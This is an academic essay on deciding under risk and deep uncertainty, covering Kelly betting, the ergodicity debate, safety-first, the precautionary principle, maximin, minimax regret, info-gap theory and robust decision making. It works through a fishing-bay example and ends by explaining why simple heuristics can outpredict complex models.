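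Kelly's stake maximises growth only if the estimate of $p$ is right. A gambler who thinks her chance of winning is 60% will stake 20% of her money on each bet. If the true chance is 55%, her money won't grow, whereas a flat rule of staking 10% would give her growth of 0.5% a bet. If the true chance is 60%, the flat rule would give her 1.5% a bet instead of 2%. The flat rule therefore loses her about half a percentage point when her estimate is right and gains her about as much when it is five points too high. Whether it is worth following depends on how often she overestimates her chances.

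Irreversible losses are therefore a reason to avoid plans that maximise next year's average outcome, but not a reason to avoid optimisation in general, because a planner who knows the odds and maximises long-run growth already keeps some resources in reserve.

### Whether expected utility already covers ruin

The physicist Ole Peters bases his criticism of economics on examples like the coin game. A quantity is ergodic if its average over many parallel copies of a process equals its average over one long run. Money in the coin game is not ergodic, because the average over many players grows by 5% a round while nearly every player's money shrinks. Peters and Gell-Mann argue that a person lives through one sequence of rounds and cannot share winnings with parallel copies of herself, so she should maximise the growth of her wealth over time. They argue that to do this she needs to know how gains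 accumulate over repeated rounds, but does not need a utility function.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions over outcomes, even for one person making one decision, and doesn't require anyone to receive the average outcome. An economist can represent aversion to ruin with a utility function that falls steeply as wealth approaches zero. Logarithmic utility falls without limit, so a person who has it refuses any bet that might leave her with nothing. Peters accepts in an earlier paper, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, that his criterion is mathematically equivalent to the logarithmic utility that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century.

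Expected utility theory also allows other attitudes to risk. Economists often write $u(x)=x^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, where a higher $\gamma$ means more aversion to risk and $\gamma=1$ stands for the logarithm. If the owner of the seed bank has $\gamma=2$, she germinates 16.7% of the seeds. If she has $\gamma=0.5$, which is square-root utility, she germinates 75% and gets no long-run growth. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows the same pattern for investors who divide their money between a safe asset and shares. If shares return $\mu-r$ more than the safe asset on average, with volatility $\sigma$, the two theories recommend putting these fractions of wealth into shares:

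$$\theta_{\text{growth}}=\frac{\mu-r}{\sigma^2},\qquad \theta_{\text{utility}}=\frac{\mu-r}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

They agree only when $\gamma=1$.

The disagreement is over whether the owner who germinates 75% is making a mistake. Peters objects in the earlier paper that a free choice of utility function can justify reckless behaviour. Economists can answer that she values the rare enormous harvest enough to accept the likely result. Doctor and colleagues also show that growth can be a bad guide over a short run. Suppose someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A divides her money by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies it by ten each round, except that each time there is a one in 10,000 chance that it instead divides her money by a one followed by 200,000 zeros. Process A has the higher long-run growth rate, but nearly everyone would choose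 process B, because A leaves her with a fraction of a cent while B gives her $10 million with a probability above 99.9%.

An experiment offers some support for Peters. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) found that people's choices were close to logarithmic utility when gains multiplied and close to linear utility when they added. Doctor and colleagues, commenting on an early version, object that the experimenters paid out on only ten randomly drawn rounds of 312 and replaced sequences that ended outside a fixed range. The gains were therefore not purely multiplicative. Multiplied gains are also harder to judge, which by itself could make people more cautious.

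Doctor and colleagues are right that expected utility theory can represent aversion to ruin. But the theory does not specify how averse to be, and an analyst who maximizes expected money instead of expected utility will recommend the coin game. For plants, competition is a reason to favour long-run growth, because a large lineage that grows by 25% a year will almost certainly outnumber one that does not grow. A person or a fishing authority has no such external reason and has to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for growth.

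### Safety first

In 1952, the economist A. D. Roy proposed a more direct way to deal with ruin. Under his safety-first rule, a decision-maker sets a floor below which an outcome would be a disaster, then chooses the option least likely to fall below it. The rule fits Peterson's definition of a catastrophe as an outcome at or below a threshold.

Roy did not assume that people know the full distribution of outcomes. If an option has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the floor $d$ is below the mean, Chebyshev's inequality gives

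$$P(X\le d)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{(\mu-d)^2}$$

The limit is lowest for the option with the highest value of $(\mu-d)/\sigma$, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the floor.

Suppose a boat owner in the bay loses her boat if she earns less than £50,000 in a year. Fishing for tuna would earn her £100,000 on average, with a standard deviation of £30,000. A mixed catch would earn her £80,000 on average, with a standard deviation of £10,000. The £50,000 threshold is 1.7 standard deviations below the mean for tuna and three below the mean for the mixed catch. If earnings follow a bell curve, her chance of losing the boat in one year is 4.8% with tuna and 0.13% with the mixed catch. Over 100 independent years, her chance of losing it at some point is 99% with tuna and 13% with the mixed catch. To reduce her risk this much, she would give up an average of £20,000 a year.

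The choice depends heavily on the floor. If she must earn £75,000, the tuna has a 20% chance of failure and the mixed catch 31%, so safety-first favours the tuna. If she must earn £110,000, the mixed catch almost never earns enough, but the tuna gives her a chance. Gambling can be the safest choice for somebody who is already close to ruin. Similarly, Law and Xue mention that a starving animal may search for food more aggressively despite the greater danger from predators.

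Safety-first also treats all outcomes on the same side of the floor alike. A boat owner who follows it strictly would give up any amount of extra income to reduce a 0.13% risk to 0.12%. This makes sense if everything above the floor is about equally good, but few people value money that way. The rule also requires estimates of the mean and standard deviation, while maximin requires only the worst outcome of each choice.

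### The precautionary principle, premise by premise

Taleb and colleagues propose a public policy rule for avoiding ruin. If people suspect that an action could cause severe harm to public health or the environment, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and its proponents must supply the proof. The rule applies only to systemic harm, meaning harm that could spread through a whole system and destroy it. They argue that it covers genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross-breed beyond anyone's control, but not small-scale nuclear power, whose accidents are local and well studied.

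They distinguish recoverable harm from ruin, and point out that small risks of ruin add up when they are taken repeatedly. A society that accepts one small chance of ruin as reasonable will accept the next on the same grounds, so they say society should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. This is a good argument against a policy of accepting such risks, but a weaker one against a single action, because a society could accept one risk and refuse the next.

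Taleb and colleagues also argue that evidence of ruin comes too late. People usually manage risk by learning from accidents, but nobody can learn from an accident that ends everything. Heino and colleagues point out that a society destroyed by such an event would not be there to discuss it. A long record without disaster may therefore be misleading, and Taleb and colleagues compare it to surviving a round of Russian roulette. Yet they rely on such a record themselves when they argue that ordinary natural variations are safe because the Earth has survived trillions of them. The Earth's record has the same survivorship bias, since anyone who examines it must live on a planet that survived.

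Taleb and colleagues argue that doubt about a model is a reason for more caution, because wider uncertainty makes extreme losses more likely. If the boat owner's mixed catch really has a standard deviation of £20,000 instead of £10,000, with the same average, her chance of falling below £50,000 rises from 0.13% to 6.7%. Someone who distrusts climate models should therefore worry more about the climate, unless their doubts also give them a reason to expect less warming.

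The claim that ruin is infinitely harmful is the least convincing part of the argument. Taleb and colleagues reason that the harm lasts forever, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. But by the same reasoning, a permanent benefit would be infinite too. And if every option, including doing nothing, carries some chance of ruin, then every option has infinite expected harm, and the calculation gives the same result whether the chance of ruin is one in a billion or one in two.

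A government could instead follow safety-first and always choose the option with the lowest chance of ruin. It would then have to give up any benefit, however large, to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin, which would forbid almost everything. Taleb and colleagues respond to the objection that their principle causes paralysis by noting that one person's death while crossing the road does not spread to everyone else. This exempts most daily decisions from the principle, but it does not help a government whose options all carry some systemic risk. They also treat some chances as practically zero, which requires someone to estimate the chance and decide what counts as zero.

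Treating ruin as a very large but finite loss avoids these problems. If ruin is a million times as bad as a project is good, the project is worth doing only when its chance of causing ruin is below about one in a million. This standard is strict, but a project can meet it.

Even if a butterfly can set off a tornado, fear of catastrophe is no reason to avoid every action. A small disturbance can change when storms occur without changing how often they occur, and nobody has reason to think that scratching one's nose is more likely to cause a disaster than to prevent one. Taleb and colleagues argue instead that this kind of sensitivity belongs mainly to systems with few variables. That is doubtful, since tiny errors also grow quickly in detailed models of the atmosphere.

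Whether a particular technology threatens a whole system depends on how that technology works, so the mathematics of ruin alone cannot show that genetically modified crops could cause it. Taleb and colleagues say that expertise in biology cannot replace an understanding of probability, just as nobody asks a carpenter about the odds at roulette. But a probabilist can calculate those odds only after somebody has found out how the wheel works, and assessing the risk from modified crops likewise requires knowledge of their biology.

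### When precaution carries its own risk

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that most decisions carry risks whichever option is chosen. Refusing nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and refusing a new crop may mean less food. A principle that forbids every step that could lead to catastrophe can therefore forbid both taking a step and refusing to take it.

Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. They say that hunger comes mainly from bad policy and that there are safer remedies than genetically modified crops, such as using less American maize for fuel. If so, refusing the crops need not cause a famine. But this reply depends on comparing the alternatives, including how likely governments are to adopt them, so even by their argument the risks of refusing have to be weighed.

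They also warn that preventive measures can create new systemic risks, and they prefer removing a source of danger to adding something meant to counteract it. In the bay, this would favour fishing less over releasing a new species to control a predator. The advice suits dangers that people create and can stop creating, but it does not help against an asteroid or a natural epidemic, where there may be no harmful activity to remove.

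When a risk of ruin recurs, taking a one-time risk to end it can be safer than living with it. Suppose a society faces a 0.1% chance of ruin every year, and a single measure would end that danger for good but has a 1% chance of causing ruin itself. Refusing the measure is safer for the first ten years, but over a century it leaves a 9.5% chance of ruin, more than nine times the risk of acting.

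## How robustness across environments is measured

A fishing authority rarely knows both the chance of ruin if it acts and the chance if it waits, so it usually cannot compare the two. It can still compare how its policies would fare in different environments, but the result depends on the method it uses.

### Performance as a curve

*Robustness in a Variable Environment* (Gluck, McNamara and colleagues, 2012) describes robustness as a relation between performance and some condition that can change. For example, a car engine starts more reliably at some temperatures than at others, and plotting reliability against temperature gives a curve. The original air-cooled Volkswagen engine started more reliably in the cold than its water-cooled rivals, so it was more robust to cold. Robustness is a matter of degree and is always relative to a particular condition, so an engine that copes well with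 cold may still fail on dirty fuel.

The main example is an imaginary animal looking for food. One number from 0 to 10 describes the environment, such as how fast prey arrive. Another number from 0 to 10 describes the animal's policy, such as how strongly it prefers a known food source to looking for a new one. When the environment is at about 2, the best policy is 4, but at about 3 that policy is catastrophic. A policy of 9 gives steadier results over the whole range, but does much worse than some other policies when the environment value is low. Anyone who tested the two policies only at 2 would choose 4 and miss its failure at 3.

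Showing that a policy is optimal under fixed conditions does not establish how robust it is. Optimality and robustness overlap more when the analyst optimises over more conditions. For example, an analyst is still optimising when they average each policy's performance over the whole range from 0 to 10 and pick the policy with the highest average. Gluck and colleagues accept that a broad enough notion of optimality can always include robustness. The useful distinction is between a policy chosen for one environment and a policy chosen for many.

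Flexibility differs from robustness but can produce it, because an animal that could measure its environment and adjust its policy would do well across the whole range. But measuring takes time, during which the animal may be following the wrong policy, and adjusting needs extra machinery. An unlucky sample can also mislead the animal into a mistake that one with a fixed policy of 9 cannot make. For example, if the environment is at 3 and the flexible animal takes it for 2, it will switch to a policy of 4, which is the catastrophic one.

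To compare curves, people reduce each one to a number, such as its average, its spread or its lowest point. A small spread is a popular measure of robustness, but it isn't enough, since a boat that never leaves the harbour has zero spread because it earns nothing in any weather. Claims of robustness are also easy to make. Gluck and colleagues remark that one can explain an apparently poor policy by saying that it would do well in some other environment. That explanation needs evidence that the other environment occurs.

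### Three options in three environments

Suppose the authority in the bay is choosing among three policies for the next ten years. The plan is to catch as much as its model recommends. The rule is to stop fishing whenever the stock falls below a set level. The cautious option is to close the fishery and rent the bay to a sailing school for a fixed sum. The table gives invented ten-year incomes in millions of pounds. The third environment is a disease that the model leaves out. Under the plan, the disease makes the stock collapse and leaves a large bill for supporting the crews.

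| | Normal breeding | Poor breeding | Disease | Expected value | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 100 | 60 | −100 | **92.8** | −100 | 155 |
| Rule | 70 | 60 | 50 | 68.8 | 50 | **30** |
| Cautious option | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | **55** | 45 |

If the probabilities of the three environments are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the plan's expected value is $0.90\times100+0.08\times60-0.02\times100=92.8$, well above the others.

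Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s, uses no probabilities. If $u(a,e)$ is the income from option $a$ in environment $e$, it selects

$$\max_a\min_e u(a,e)$$

The worst outcomes are −100, 50 and 55, so maximin picks the cautious option.

Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with the best one available in the same environment:

$$\min_a\max_e\left[\max_b u(b,e)-u(a,e)\right]$$

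The best incomes in the three environments are 100, 60 and 55. The rule falls short of them by 30, 0 and 5, so its largest regret is 30. The cautious option's largest regret is 45, in normal years, and the plan's is 155, if the disease strikes. The rule is therefore the minimax regret choice.

If the probabilities are reliable, the case for the plan is strong. With the other two environments kept in the same proportion, the disease would need a probability of about 16% before the rule had the higher expected value. At 2%, the plan would have to lose more than 1,300 in the disease for the rule to overtake it. That could happen if the collapse is a catastrophe, because −100 would then greatly understate the harm. (Safety-first, with a floor of zero, would reject only the plan.)

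Under maximin, a decision-maker accepts a loss of 15 in normal years to gain 5 if the disease strikes, however rare the disease is. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) illustrates this caution with sealed envelopes, of which a person may open only one. One envelope may hold $2, $4 million or some other large sum. Another holds either $201 or $202. Maximin favors the second because its worst outcome is $199 better.

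Minimax regret is less cautious, but its ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose that, instead of choosing one of its three options, the authority could sign a contract that pays 100 if the disease strikes and nothing otherwise. The contract's largest regret is 100, so minimax regret does not select it. But the contract raises the best income under the disease from 55 to 100, which raises the rule's regret under the disease to 50. The cautious option's regret is now 45 both under the disease and in normal years. Minimax regret therefore now ranks the cautious option above the rule, although the income from each is unchanged.

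One can defend the switch, because an authority that turns down the contract does give up 100 if the disease strikes. Still, it is odd that the choice between two options should depend on a third that nobody wants, and whoever draws up the list of options can use this to steer the result. Expected value and maximin do not have this problem. Anyone who claims that a rule has low regret should therefore say which alternatives they compared it with.

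### Environments in which every option fails

Maximin has a different weakness. Suppose a volcanic eruption would destroy the bay whatever the authority did, causing a loss of 500. Every option then has the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks the plan and the rule equally. Minimax regret still selects the rule, because every option has zero regret in the eruption, which therefore doesn't change any option's maximum regret.

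*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways of generating mazes to train software agents. The first scatters obstacles at random, which seldom produces anything like a maze. The second uses a program that designs mazes to make the agent score as badly as possible, which it can do by walling off the goal. The third rewards the program for the gap between the agent's score and a second agent's score in the same maze. The program gets no reward for an unsolvable maze, because both agents fail, so it has to build mazes that are difficult but possible. Agents trained the third way did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained the other two ways. The gap only estimates regret, since the second agent may also miss the best route.

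They also proved that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds in every environment where success is possible, provided three conditions hold. Every reward must count as either a success, between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, or a failure, between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$. The gap between the worst success and the best failure, $S_{\min}-F_{\max}$, must be wider than either range. And there must be at least one policy that succeeds in all the environments where success is possible.

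If a policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, its regret in those environments is at most the width of the success range, because the best policy also succeeds there. In the remaining environments every policy fails, so its regret is at most the width of the failure range. A policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret at least as large as the gap between the two ranges, which is wider than either range. Minimax regret therefore never selects it.

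Suppose an income of 50 or more counts as success in the table without the contract or the eruption. The successes range from 50 to 100 and the only failure is −100, so the gap between the best failure and the worst success is 150. The theorem therefore applies and rules out the plan. But if the authority needs 52, the rule's 50 becomes a failure, the gap shrinks to 5, and the theorem no longer applies. Minimax regret still picks the rule, which now fails under the disease, although the cautious option always succeeds. An authority with a firm minimum therefore has to check each option against it directly.

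The theorem also assumes that some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible. Such a policy may not exist if one disease requires heavy fishing to thin out the stock, another requires no fishing, and nobody can tell the two apart in time.

### Guaranteeing a share of the best result

Regret can also be a ratio instead of a difference. In the original table, the rule earns at least 70% of the best income in every environment, and the cautious option earns at least 55%. The plan does not guarantee any positive share.

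In *Robust Sequential Search*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2020) apply this kind of measure to a person who sees offers one at a time and doesn't know what later ones will be like. She starts with an outside option, which is something she already has. She can go back to any earlier offer, but waiting makes every payoff worth less. Under maximin, she doesn't search at all, because in the worst environment nothing better ever arrives.

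Schlag and Zapechelnyuk instead compare her expected payoff with that of someone who holds a particular belief about the offers and acts optimally on it. They look for the rule that makes the lowest ratio of her payoff to the optimal one as high as possible, over all beliefs and after every possible sequence of offers. If offers can take only two values, the best rule guarantees at least half of the optimal payoff, even if she doesn't know what the values are. With no restriction on the offers, it guarantees at least a quarter. If the offers have an upper limit, a good enough outside option raises the guarantee, to two thirds when the option is worth a sixth of the limit and to three quarters when it is worth a third.

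Under the rule, she stops after each offer with a probability that depends only on the best offer so far and rises with it. She has to randomise because stopping for certain could mean missing a much better offer, while continuing for certain could mean waiting for one that never comes. A simpler version, in which the probability rises in a straight line, guarantees nearly as much.

These guarantees concern expected payoffs, so they do not show that the rule avoids catastrophe. A household that needs half of the best possible income to survive is not protected by a guarantee of a quarter. But the guarantees do show that a rule can use very little information and still ensure a minimum expected payoff, relative to the best possible, in every environment in a precisely defined class.

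### Limiting how bad the worst case can be

Maximin considers the worst environment on the list, however far-fetched. Economists often use a milder version. The decision-maker starts with a model, then imagines an opponent who replaces its probabilities with worse ones but pays a penalty for moving far from the model. Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, add a second penalty, for complicated worst cases. The value of an action is

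$$v=\min_p\left\{\sum_y u(y)\,p(y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}R(p\,\|\,q)+\mu H(p)\right\}$$

Here $q$ is the model's probability distribution over outcomes $y$, and $p$ is the opponent's. $R$ measures how far $p$ is from $q$, and a higher $\lambda$ means the decision-maker trusts the model less. $H$ is the entropy of $p$, which is high when the probability is spread evenly and low when a few outcomes have most of it. A higher $\mu$ means a stronger dislike of complicated worst cases.

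They conclude that this dislike favors safe actions. In their example, a risky action pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and a safe action always pays 0.4. With $\lambda=1$ and no penalty for complexity, the opponent lowers the risky action's chance of success to 0.46. With a penalty of $\mu=0.4$, the chance falls to 0.44. The penalty raises the value of both actions because the opponent now faces a larger penalty for its choice. It raises the safe action's value more because that action's worst case is spread as evenly as possible.

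With these numbers, the penalty reduces the risky action's lead under the formula only slightly, from 0.184 to 0.182, so the decision-maker still takes the risk. The penalty would change the choice only if the two actions were nearly tied.

Fudenberg and Mudekereza find a larger effect when people choose repeatedly and trust their model less after it fails. A central bank might let its currency float, retreat to a fixed exchange rate after a bad forecast, regain confidence during the calm that follows, and float it again. In Fudenberg and Mudekereza's model, a strong enough dislike of complicated worst cases ends this cycle and can leave the bank better off in the long run. The result is mathematical and uses no data from real central banks. It also assumes the bank knows which option is safe, although a fixed exchange rate can collapse too.

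### How large an error an option can survive

A fishery authority may have a best estimate of the fish stock from a survey but not know how wrong that estimate could be. In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, Ben-Haim proposes measuring how large the error can become before an option no longer achieves what the decision-maker needs. He calls this info-gap decision theory.

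Let $q$ be the unknown quantity. The set $Q(h)$ contains every value of $q$ within an error of size $h$ around the estimate, so it grows as $h$ grows. If option $r$ earns $R(r,q)$ and the decision-maker needs at least $R_c$, the robustness of the option is

$$\hat h(r,R_c)=\max\left\{h:\min_{q\in Q(h)}R(r,q)\ge R_c\right\}$$

For example, suppose the survey may have overcounted the fish by up to $h$%. In the worst case, the plan then earns $100-4h$ and the rule earns $70-h$. If the town needs an income of 40, the plan can tolerate an overcount of 15% and the rule 30%, so the rule is more robust. If the town needs 80, the plan can tolerate an overcount of 5%, but the rule falls short even if the survey is accurate. The two are equally robust when the town needs 60.

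The example shows three general features of the method. The more people demand, the less error they can tolerate. An option has no robustness if people demand exactly what the best estimate predicts, such as 100 from the plan. The preferred option can also change with the demand, which separates the method from maximin in practice. A maximin user has to state the largest possible error. If it is 20%, the plan's worst outcome is 20 and the rule's is 50, so she picks the rule even if the town needs 80, which the rule can never provide. Ben-Haim argues that people often know what they need better than they know how wrong their estimates could be.

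He also claims that robustness can stand in for the probability of survival when nobody knows the probabilities. In the bay example, if the town needs 40, the rule succeeds at every overcount where the plan succeeds, and also at those between 15% and 30%. The rule is therefore at least as likely to succeed, however likely each error is. Ben-Haim proves a more general result for outcomes that depend on a single uncertain number and always get worse, or always get better, as it rises. The result also requires the sets $Q(h)$ and the true probabilities to be what he calls coherent, which roughly means that they shift in matching ways when the decision-maker changes options. They are always coherent if the choice of option affects neither.

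In the bay, the choice could easily affect the probabilities. Crews that fear a closure might falsely report a healthier stock, making overcounts of 40% common under the rule but leaving them rare under the plan. The rule would still survive a larger error, but it might fail more often. Ben-Haim acknowledges that greater robustness need not mean a greater chance of survival. He argues that coherent sets can be found without knowing the probabilities because competition favours those who happen to use them. That is plausible for animals that look for food every day, but a city that builds one flood wall has no such history of trial and error.

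In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim describes a choice that needs no probabilities, between a familiar technology with a known result and a promising new one with an uncertain result. Keeping the familiar one is certain to succeed if its result is good enough. If it isn't, keeping it is certain to fail, so switching can't be worse. The same reasoning applies to the sailing school's rent of 55. A town that needs 50 can take it and be safe, while a town that needs 60 can do no worse by trying something else.

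### Sniedovich's objection

Sniedovich makes two criticisms of info-gap theory. He first shows that it is a special case of maximin, although Ben-Haim had presented it as radically different from existing theories. Let the decision-maker choose both an option and an error size $h$, and let the score be $h$ if the option meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't. Maximin then gives

$$\max_{r,\,h\ge0}\;\min_{q\in Q(h)}\;h\cdot\mathbf 1\left[R(r,q)\ge R_c\right]$$

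where the last factor is 1 if the requirement holds and 0 otherwise. The solution is the same as in Ben-Haim's method. According to *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, the method is also equivalent to a well-established measure called the radius of stability. Ben-Haim accepts that a modeller can always rewrite one method as the other, but points out that the two require different information from the decision-maker.

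The second criticism matters more to anyone using the method. The calculation starts at the estimate and works outward until the best option fails, so nothing beyond that point affects the answer. The rule in the bay survives a 30% overcount whether the survey could be wrong by 35% or by 500%. In Sniedovich's example, an investor choosing between two assets needs an average of 10 back for each unit invested. If she estimates their future values at 16 and 14, the method's most robust choice is to put 60% of her money in the first. If she estimates 20 and 20, it is an equal split, with almost twice the robustness. When the estimates are little better than guesses, she has no reason to trust either answer. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, concludes that such methods are unsuitable when the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast and nobody knows the likelihoods.

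Ben-Haim replies that knowing how large an error an option can survive is useful exactly when nobody knows the largest possible error. If the option can survive a large error, people can be confident over a wide range around their estimate, and if it can survive only a small one, they know to be wary. This is reasonable, but somebody still has to judge what counts as large. A tolerance of 30% is reassuring if past surveys were within 10% of the truth and worrying if some were off by 50%. That judgement requires some of the information about errors that the method was supposed to do without.

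The method also doesn't measure how badly an option fails. A town that needs an income of 80 would choose the plan, which meets that requirement up to an overcount of 5%. If the overcount is 50%, the plan loses 100 while the rule still earns 20. To guard against catastrophe, the town should set the requirement at the level where catastrophe begins, regardless of the income it hopes for. If that level is zero, the plan meets the requirement up to an overcount of 25%, and the rule up to 70%.

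### Testing policies in many simulated futures

Analysts can avoid relying on a single estimate by testing each policy in many different futures. RAND developed a popular method for this, called robust decision making. Analysts build a computer model and list policies, such as several heights for a city's flood wall. They run every policy through many plausible futures and score the results, for example by regret or by how often the city floods. They then use the results to design new policies and to add futures that reveal differences between the policies. They repeat this until the improvements become small or the analysis becomes too expensive.

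The search for new policies is as important as the scoring. Suppose a wall fails in 150 of 1,000 simulated futures, and the sea rises quickly in nearly all of those 150. The analysts could recommend a higher wall, or they could add a new policy of building the lower wall on stronger foundations and raising it once the sea passes a set mark. A long calculation would then have produced a simple threshold rule. The 150 failures do not mean that the wall has a 15% chance of failing, because the analysts did not choose the futures by likelihood.

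The Thames Estuary 2100 project, which planned improvements to London's flood wall, used ideas from this family of methods alongside conventional decision theory. In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites the project as an innovative case. It shows that a public body can use such methods for a very high-stakes decision, but nobody will know for decades how well its choices have worked.

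Thorstad argues that robust decision making, info-gap theory and scenario planning are themselves heuristics. They leave out much of the relevant information (scenario planning has managers consider only two to four contrasting futures) and draw only some of the conclusions that the rest would support. Like satisficing, they cover the search for options as well as the final choice. They also give detailed guidance on building the model, which conventional decision theory usually takes as given.

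This gives Thorstad a reply to people who ask why institutions don't simply maximise expected utility. Expected utility might be the right standard for judging a decision without being the right procedure for making one. Under deep uncertainty, a full set of probabilities can be extremely expensive to produce, and Thorstad says that most reputable consultants will often refuse to try. He replies similarly to Sniedovich's complaint that info-gap theory is only maximin. The theory may still offer new instructions for the steps leading up to the final choice, even if its rule for making that choice is old.

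Thorstad argues persuasively that these methods are procedures and that they leave a lot out. But robust decision making can require a team of modellers and thousands of computer runs, so it is not a simple rule in the sense of taking few steps. His argument that institutions would often be rational to use such methods depends largely on the methods being suited to institutions, which have staff, deliberate in groups and face high stakes. That makes it likely that institutions can use the methods, but we would need evidence about results to know whether they then make better decisions.

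### Which environments to include

Every result so far depends on which environments are included. In the original table, minimax regret selects the rule. In a possible fourth environment, crews falsify the survey, so the plan earns −180, the rule −150 and the cautious option 55. Including it raises the rule's largest regret to 205, and minimax regret switches to the cautious option. In a fifth, the fish breed normally but the sailing school goes bankrupt after the crews have sold their boats, so the plan earns 100, the rule 70 and the cautious option −200. Adding this environment to the other four raises the cautious option's largest regret to 300, and both minimax regret and maximin select the rule.

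No rule is robust to every environment, because for any action a rule prescribes after a given observation, there is a conceivable environment that produces the same observation and in which that action is fatal. Gluck and colleagues make the same point about their two foraging policies, calling the question of which curve is better "formally unanswerable in any absolute sense". The answer depends on which environments occur, how often, and whether a single failure is fatal or only lowers the average.

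Leaving an environment out can hide a policy's worst failure, as happened when the fishery model omitted the disease. But Ben-Haim warns that a worst-case analysis covering every event consistent with the laws of science may be too conservative to be useful. People can use theory to add environments they haven't seen, as an engineer does when she works out how a bridge would behave in a wind that has never blown there. Natural selection, by contrast, fits organisms only to environments that have already occurred. Even with theory, people can test only against dangers that somebody has thought of.

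## Why a rule that ignores information can do better

Researchers have given two reasons why a rule that ignores information can do better than one that uses it. First, a fishing authority, for example, has records for only a limited number of years, and a method that closely fits a short record also fits the chance variation in it. Second, the records cover only the conditions that occurred in those years, and a finely adjusted response may be badly wrong in new conditions. The two arguments rest on different assumptions, though people often conflate them, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for the other.

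### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose the authority wants to predict how much the stock in the bay will change next year, in thousands of tonnes. The yearly changes have a true mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, but the authority doesn't know this. It can predict the average change over the $n$ years on record, or ignore the record and always predict 0.

Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

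$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction over many samples. Variance measures how widely those predictions scatter from one sample to another. Noise is the unpredictability of the new case itself, which no method can remove. The noise here is $5^2=25$.

The guess of 0 has a squared bias of 1 and no variance, so its expected squared error is 26. The average has no bias, but its variance is $25/n$. With five years of records its expected squared error is $5+25=30$, so the guess is better. The two methods tie at 25 years, and the average is better after that. The guess does well only when the true mean is near 0. If the true mean were 10, the guess would have a squared bias of 100 and would do worse than an average based on a single year.

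A compromise that statisticians call shrinkage can beat both methods. The authority could multiply the average by $n/(n+25)$, which is a sixth after five years and a half after 25. With a true mean of 1, the squared bias and the variance then add up to $25/(n+25)$, which is less than the total for either method at every sample size. After 25 years it is 0.5, against 1 for both the guess and the plain average. This weakens the case for ignoring data, because the calculation supports giving a small sample less weight rather than discarding it. But choosing the right weight requires some idea of how far the true mean is from 0. With a true mean of 10 and five years of records, the same multiplier gives a total of about 70, against 5 for the plain average.

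### Tests of simple predictors

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, demonstrate overfitting with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomial curves, whose degree limits how often they can bend, to samples of 30 days. Higher-degree curves always fitted the sample more closely, but predictions for other days were best at degree 4 and got worse beyond it. They then invented a place whose true temperature pattern had degree 3, to measure bias and variance separately. A degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true pattern.

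They also report tests of a heuristic called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, someone using it checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable. One clue might be whether a city has a football team in the top league. She stops at the first clue that favours one city and ignores the rest. A second heuristic, tallying, counts the clues in favour of each city and gives them equal weight. The standard statistical method, multiple regression, calculates the weights that best fit past cases.

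Researchers compared the three methods on 20 sets of data, including dropout rates at Chicago high schools, and tested each method on cases they had not used to fit it. Regression fitted the original cases best but predicted the new ones worst. Take-the-best predicted the new cases best on average, although it looked up only 2.4 clues per comparison and the other two methods used 7.7. When the researchers asked audiences to guess the result beforehand, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

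Nick Chater and colleagues then tested take-the-best against stronger methods, including a neural network, on the city problem. It did as well or better when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but worse when they learned from more. Brighton pointed out that the test had included the cities the methods learned from, which favours methods that overfit. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best did better than the other methods at every sample size.

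Take-the-best seems to get its advantage from ignoring how the clues overlap. A more careful version reorders the clues to allow for those already checked. In the city test, this version did only about as well as the complex methods, because estimating the overlaps from few cases adds variance. But it beat take-the-best in an artificial environment where the clues were unrelated to one another, even though take-the-best had no bias there. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that simple rules do best when observations are few and noisy. The same reasoning may help explain why splitting savings equally sometimes beats Markowitz's method.

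These tests are good evidence against the belief that more information always improves a prediction. They are weaker evidence against optimisation, since ordinary regression doesn't shrink its weights, and Gigerenzer and Brighton mention a version that does and often predicts better. The scores also count every mistake equally, so a fishing rule could score well by being right in 95 years out of 100, even if it is wrong in the five years when the stock is close to collapse.

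### Coarser rules for higher stakes

A coarse rule gives the same response to many situations that people could tell apart. *Coarse decision making and overfitting* (Al-Najjar and Pai, 2014) models people who choose such a rule although they could follow a finer one. They use classical statistics, which doesn't start from a prior belief, and they make their rule coarser to avoid overfitting. How coarse it should be depends mainly on how much data they have.

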